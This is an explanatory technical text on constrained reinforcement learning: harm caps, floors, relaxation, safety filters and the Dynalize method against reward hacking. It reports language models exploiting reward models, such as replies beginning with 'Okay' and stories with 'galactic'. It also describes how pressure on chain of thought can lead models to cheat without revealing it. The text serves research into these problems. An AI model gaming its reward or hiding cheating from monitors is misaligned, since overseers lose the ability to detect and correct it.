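A limit on total change misses harmful actions that look like ordinary behaviour, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Designers therefore usually limit particular harms as well. They have to decide how to divide the permitted harm among the limits, how to enforce the limits, and what to do if the limits turn out to be incomplete or impossible to meet.

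### Separate caps or one cap on the total

Suppose an engineer will accept 0.4 units of harm per task in the example with options A, B and C. The engineer can cap each harm at 0.2 or cap the total at 0.4. Under separate caps, the best policy uses A and B for 20% of tasks each and C for the rest, which earns 6.0. Under the joint cap, the best policy uses A for 40% of tasks and C for the rest, because replacing C with A adds 6 units of reward per unit of harm, while replacing C with B adds only 4. This policy earns 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, but it raises harm 1 to 0.4 and reduces harm 2 to zero.

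A joint cap has the same effect as separate caps that split the total in the way that gives the highest reward. In the example, that split gives the whole 0.4 to harm 1. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) describes the choice of split for a system that must divide one total budget among several users.

Joint caps suit harms that do equal damage per unit, such as carbon dioxide from two chimneys. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ again as the damage per unit of each harm, the joint cap is better whenever

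$$6.4 - 0.4w_1 > 6.0 - 0.2w_1 - 0.2w_2$$

which means that $w_1$ exceeds $w_2$ by less than 2. With both weights at 8, the joint cap gives a true value of 3.2, compared with 2.8 for separate caps. If $w_1$ is 12, the values are 1.6 and 2.0, and the separate caps are better.

Separate caps suit harms that fall on different people, or whose damage grows faster than their amount. If damage is proportional to the square of each harm, putting all 0.4 units into harm 1 does twice as much damage as dividing them equally between the two harms. An engineer can also combine separate caps with a cap on the total. With a total of at most 0.4 and each harm at most 0.3, the policy uses A for 30% of tasks and B for 10%, and earns 6.2.

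Joint caps are more sensitive to measurement errors than separate caps, because a joint cap can move the whole allowance to whichever harm the engineer measures worst. Suppose the measure of harm 2 records only half of it. B then seems to add 8 units of reward per unit of harm, more than A adds, so under the joint cap the policy uses B for 80% of tasks. The true total harm is 0.8, twice what the engineer intended. Under separate caps, the same error lets the policy use B for 40% of tasks, and the true total is 0.6.

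Researchers sometimes combine costs only for convenience. Stooke and colleagues, for instance, use a single cost to simplify their notation. That causes no problem in a derivation, but if a system were trained with a combined cost, the reward would determine which harm occurs.

### Floors on task performance

A policy can often meet every cap on harm by doing nothing useful. Roy and colleagues saw this when they trained their video-game character under five constraints at once. The character had learned to reach its goal under each constraint alone, but under all five it met the limits and failed the task entirely. Training could not easily change this behaviour without breaking a limit. When they also required the character to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes, it learned to do so and still met the other five constraints.

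A floor on the reward itself helps during training by giving the task enough weight to compete with the caps. It can't improve the solution of a CMDP, which already maximises reward within the caps. If the best policy within the caps earns more than the floor, the floor changes nothing, and if it earns less, no policy can meet all the requirements. With both harms capped at 0.2 in the example, a floor of 5 has no effect and a floor of 7 can't be met.

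The task needs this extra weight partly because of how Roy and colleagues keep their multipliers from growing without limit. They normalise the multipliers so that these and the weight on the reward always add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the reward, $a_0$ is a constant, and the $z_k$ are numbers that training adjusts. Safe RLHF bounds its updates in a similar way for a single constraint.

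Roy and colleagues tested normalisation by first requiring that the character never touch the ground, which was impossible, and then switching to a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. Training remained stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing, the network that predicts future reward and cost diverged, and performance collapsed.

But normalisation can leave very little weight for the task. With five constraints and every $z_k$ equal to $a_0$, the reward has a sixth of the weight. If one $z_k$ then rises by 3, that constraint has 80% of the weight and the reward only 4%. A floor on the success rate adds another multiplier, which grows while the character succeeds too rarely. If that multiplier's $z$ also rises by 3, the floor has 44% of the weight.

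However, success is a sparse signal because it comes only at the end of an episode, whereas the ordinary reward also includes credit for moving towards the goal. Roy and colleagues therefore weight the ordinary reward by $\lambda_0$ or by the floor's multiplier, whichever is larger. They call this a bootstrap constraint, and it improved task performance much faster than the plain floor did. On a larger map, with four constraints and a bootstrap constraint, the character still learned the task within its limits, but training took up to 50 million steps.

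*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out this algorithm step by step. It trains the policy on a random sample of all stored experience but updates the multipliers using only the most recent steps, so they respond to the policy's current behaviour. The update for the floor on success has the opposite sign to the others, so its multiplier rises when success is too rare.

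The earlier *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) sets a minimum reward as the constraint and reduces the cost as far as that minimum allows. This suits tasks where it is clear what level of performance is good enough and the cost, such as energy use, should be as low as possible. It doesn't guarantee that the cost will stay below any particular limit. In the example, the policy that earns at least 7 with the least total harm uses A for half of all tasks, which causes 0.5 units of harm 1.

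Roy and colleagues' floors work by encouraging the policy to break the caps temporarily, and later training fixes the violations. That is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real robot. A floor also depends on a good definition of success. For example, if a customer-service conversation counts as successful when the customer stops writing, a 99% floor would encourage the model to drive customers away.

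Yes-or-no costs make floors and caps easy to express in the same form. To require a behaviour instead of limiting it, an engineer swaps the 1s and 0s. Roy and colleagues point out that this avoids a side effect of ordinary bonuses and penalties. A per-step bonus can lead a policy to prolong the episode, and a per-step penalty can lead it to end the episode early. However, a yes-or-no cost treats slight and disastrous violations alike, so an engineer may need a second cost for the disastrous ones.

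### When the limits can't all be met

In an earlier version of the example, A and B could each handle at most 20% of tasks and C at most 50%, which left 10% of tasks with no permitted option.

One solution is to rank the limits by importance. Training first reduces violations of the top limit as far as possible, then reduces violations of the next without increasing those of the first, and so on. Any two of the three limits in the example are compatible, so the whole 10% goes to the option whose limit is ranked last.

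The engineer only has to rank the limits, which is easier than putting a number on each harm. But because the ranking is absolute, training will accept any violation of a lower limit for a tiny improvement in a higher one. The ranking also needs some tolerance for noise, because otherwise a measured harm that fluctuates around its limit would keep taking precedence over everything ranked below it.

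Resilient relaxation instead loosens the limits at a price. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, introduced it for ordinary supervised learning, where engineers often want a property without knowing how much of it is realistic. An image classifier should recognise a rotated object, for example, but nobody knows in advance how insensitive to rotation it should be. Ding and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning. If $u_k$ is the amount by which training loosens limit $k$, and $h(u)$ is the price of loosening, the problem becomes

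$$\max_{\pi,\; u \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k + u_k$$

Training should loosen a limit for as long as the extra reward exceeds the extra price. The multiplier $\lambda_k$ is the reward gained per unit of loosening, so at the solution

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial u_k} = \lambda_k$$

for every limit that training loosens. A simple choice is $h(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_k u_k^2$, under which each further unit of loosening is more expensive than the last. The condition then gives $u_k = \lambda_k/\alpha$, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also derives.

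When only the two harms are capped, each at 0.2, the multipliers are 6 and 4. If $\alpha$ is 40, training loosens the caps by 0.15 and 0.10, to 0.35 and 0.30. The reward rises from 6.0 to 7.3, and the penalty for loosening the caps is 0.65. This policy uses C for 35% of tasks, so it also meets the 50% limit on C, and the three limits no longer conflict.

With a higher penalty for violations, training loosens the limits only as much as necessary and spreads the violation across all three. The table compares the solutions.

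| Method | A | B | C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, limit on C last | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Priority, limit on B last | 20% | 30% | 50% | 6.4 |
| Priority, limit on A last | 30% | 20% | 50% | 6.6 |
| Relaxation, $\alpha = 400$ | 24% | 23.5% | 52.5% | 6.4 |
| Relaxation, $\alpha = 40$ | 35% | 30% | 35% | 7.3 |

The way the penalty for loosening a cap grows also matters. Hounie and colleagues show that penalising each unit of loosening at a constant rate makes the method essentially equivalent to a fixed penalty, and the result is just as sensitive to the number chosen. With only the two harms capped, a constant rate of 7 leaves both caps at 0.2. A rate of 5 raises the cap on harm 1 to 0.8, because every unit of loosening up to that point gains 6.

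Ding and colleagues tested relaxation on small simulated problems. In one, a robot on a grid had to spend a minimum amount of time in each of two areas and earned reward for time in a third. They deliberately set the two minimums too high to meet. Without relaxation, the trained policy didn't monitor the third area. With relaxation, it divided its time among all three and earned more reward. A higher penalty for relaxing the constraints led to less relaxation, as expected from the theory. When the penalty was low, the simpler of their two algorithms kept oscillating, while an optimistic version, similar to the one Li and colleagues used for language models, converged.

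The main danger is that the method loosens a limit because it greatly reduces reward, regardless of how serious the harm is. In the example, it loosens the cap on harm 1 more than the cap on harm 2 because A yields more reward. If harm 1 were an injury and harm 2 a delay, that would be the wrong choice. An engineer can correct this by setting a larger penalty for loosening the cap on harm 1, or by forbidding it. Relaxation therefore suits limits that began as rough guesses. It also reports the new thresholds, so people can see that 0.2 has become 0.35 and reject the change.

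### Filters that replace unsafe actions

Penalties and multipliers discourage harm but allow some of it while the policy learns. A safety filter checks each action before it happens and replaces an unsafe one, usually with the nearest safe action. If the filter is correct, the system stays safe throughout training and use. The filter needs a reliable model of the system, because an action counts as safe only if the system can keep meeting the constraint afterwards.

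Filters can make learning harder. Suppose a filter limits a car to 30 km/h on a street where the best speed is 25. The car does 30 whether the policy outputs 40, 80 or 90, so training gets no signal that a lower output would be better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

An engineer can treat a safety filter as part of the environment, so that the policy acts freely and learns from experience what the filter does. The engineer can also build the filter into the policy as a final layer, so that training calculates how each change to the policy would affect the filtered action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of each state, the training updates are also identical.

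The filter's placement does matter for algorithms with deterministic policies. When the filter is part of the environment, the network that estimates the value of actions should learn that all requests above 30 are equally good. Its estimates are never perfect, though, and small errors may leave enough of a slope for the policy to keep learning. When the filter is part of the policy, the calculated effect of any change directly towards or away from the safety boundary is exactly zero, so that part of the learning signal always disappears.

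The usual remedy is to combine the filter with a penalty for needing it:

$$w\,\lVert u - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

$u$ is the action the policy outputs, $u_{\text{safe}}$ is its replacement, and $w$ is a weight. An output of 90 km/h now incurs a penalty 36 times as large as an output of 40 km/h, so training pushes the policy toward lower speeds. When the filter is inside the policy, researchers have usually added this distance directly to the training loss. Markgraf and colleagues note that this added term covers only the current step and can move actions to the safety boundary but no further. They propose training a second network to predict all future penalties, so that the policy also learns to avoid situations where it will need the filter later.

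They tested the methods on balancing a pendulum, balancing a small drone, managing a building's energy and steering around obstacles. With TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, and no penalty, the filter in the environment did clearly better than the filter inside the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. In several runs with the filter inside the policy, the policy never learned the task. Both remedies improved the results of the filter inside the policy on all four tasks. The better remedy varied by task, but with it, the filter inside the policy always matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment.

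With A2C, which learns stochastic policies, every remedy slightly reduced performance on the obstacle task. The shortest safe route there runs close to the obstacles, and a penalty for needing the filter probably discourages the policy from taking it. The main comparisons show results for the best of four penalty weights for each method. On the pendulum, a large weight could greatly reduce performance when the filter was part of the environment, although the filter guarantees safety at any weight.

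A filter doesn't prevent displacement either. Suppose a filter in the example blocks A and replaces it with C. If the engineer adds the filter after training, a policy that always selects A will end up doing every task with C, earning 4 and causing no harm. If training continues with the filter in place, the policy will learn to select B, which earns 8, and harm 2 will rise to 1. Testing a filter on a finished policy can therefore miss harm that appears once the policy adapts to the filter.

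### Adding penalties as new faults appear

All these methods require someone to name the harm in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that looks for new faults while a language model is training. It starts from an ordinary reward model. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to reward. It concentrates on answers that scored better than others to the same prompt, because training already discourages the rest.

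When it finds a pattern in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a short description that a judge can check. Another check rejects the description if an existing penalty already covers it. A smaller model then judges every new answer against all the active penalties, and the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is fixed at 0.5. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more, and adds it again if the pattern returns. This happened with excessive length in creative writing.

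Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and short stories. They measured quality with benchmarks not used in training. The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100. The last column gives the reward model's average score over the final quarter of training.

| Task and method | Best quality | Final quality | Reward model's score |
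|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score while quality fell. Dynalize finished with a lower reward score but better quality on both tasks. Its final quality was also higher than the other method's best quality at any point, so stopping the other method at that point would still have produced a worse model.

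The penalties show what the policy was exploiting. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. By the end of training, over 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns Dynalize found. The average reply showed more than four of them, compared with fewer than two when Dynalize was used.

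The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmark answers, so its scores might have favoured answers that avoided the patterns it had proposed penalising. Two other language models rated the same counselling conversations, and their ratings showed advantages at least as large. But no people rated the answers, and the counselling results compare a single training run of each method, so they don't show how much the advantage would vary between runs.

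Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model. They made about 15,000 new comparisons and added them to the original 30,000. In each new comparison, the preferred answer avoided the known patterns and the other answer showed at least one. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before on test data. When they trained a policy on it, quality again rose and then fell, and most of the patterns that Dynalize discovered were new. Correcting the reward model's known mistakes had displaced exploitation onto others, which a test of average accuracy didn't reveal.

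The penalties that Dynalize adds can overlap. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations that the patient didn't ask for, such as a short lecture on how an exercise works. A reply that triggers several of these active penalties is penalised repeatedly for much the same fault, as with redundant constraints. Fixed penalties also suit some patterns poorly. Beginning a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it, so a cap on how often it happens would target the problem more directly than a penalty on every occurrence.

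The method can find faults only once they are visible in the answers, so it reacts after the policy has started to exploit them. It will not penalise a harm that leaves no trace in the text or that the judging model can't recognise. Baldo and colleagues tested one task at a time and expect that training on many tasks together could produce faults that are harder to detect. Judging every answer also takes extra computation.

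### Leaving a channel free of pressure

A measurement can stop being useful once it is used in training. The benchmarks in the Dynalize experiments revealed the fall in quality because they did not affect the reward. If they had, the policy might have learned to raise its benchmark scores without writing better answers. A designer may therefore choose to measure something but leave it out of training.

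For language models, the most important case is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers read it to find out what a model is trying to do. If a grader penalised reasoning that mentions cheating, a model could avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The second is often easier, and developers would lose the evidence of cheating that the reasoning had provided. A developer can avoid this incentive by showing the grader only the final answer.

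Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't completely isolate it from training. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, the reward model never scored the reasoning, but patterns spread to it too. In creative writing without penalties, the share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and the answer depends on the reasoning, so training on the answer also changes the reasoning.

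Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning without meaning to. Suppose a team never grades the reasoning but discards every trained model whose reasoning looks suspicious, then trains again with different settings until one looks clean. The team may end up choosing a model that cheats without revealing it in its reasoning. The more often a team selects models this way, the weaker clean reasoning becomes as evidence that a model isn't cheating, so the team needs a measurement that hasn't influenced the choice.

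A developer who leaves a channel unconstrained also has to accept whatever appears in it. That is reasonable for reasoning that only the developer reads. If users see the reasoning, or if it controls tools directly, it can cause harm and the developer may have to limit it. A separate filter could remove harmful passages before users see them while the developer keeps the original, provided that the filter's decisions don't feed back into training.
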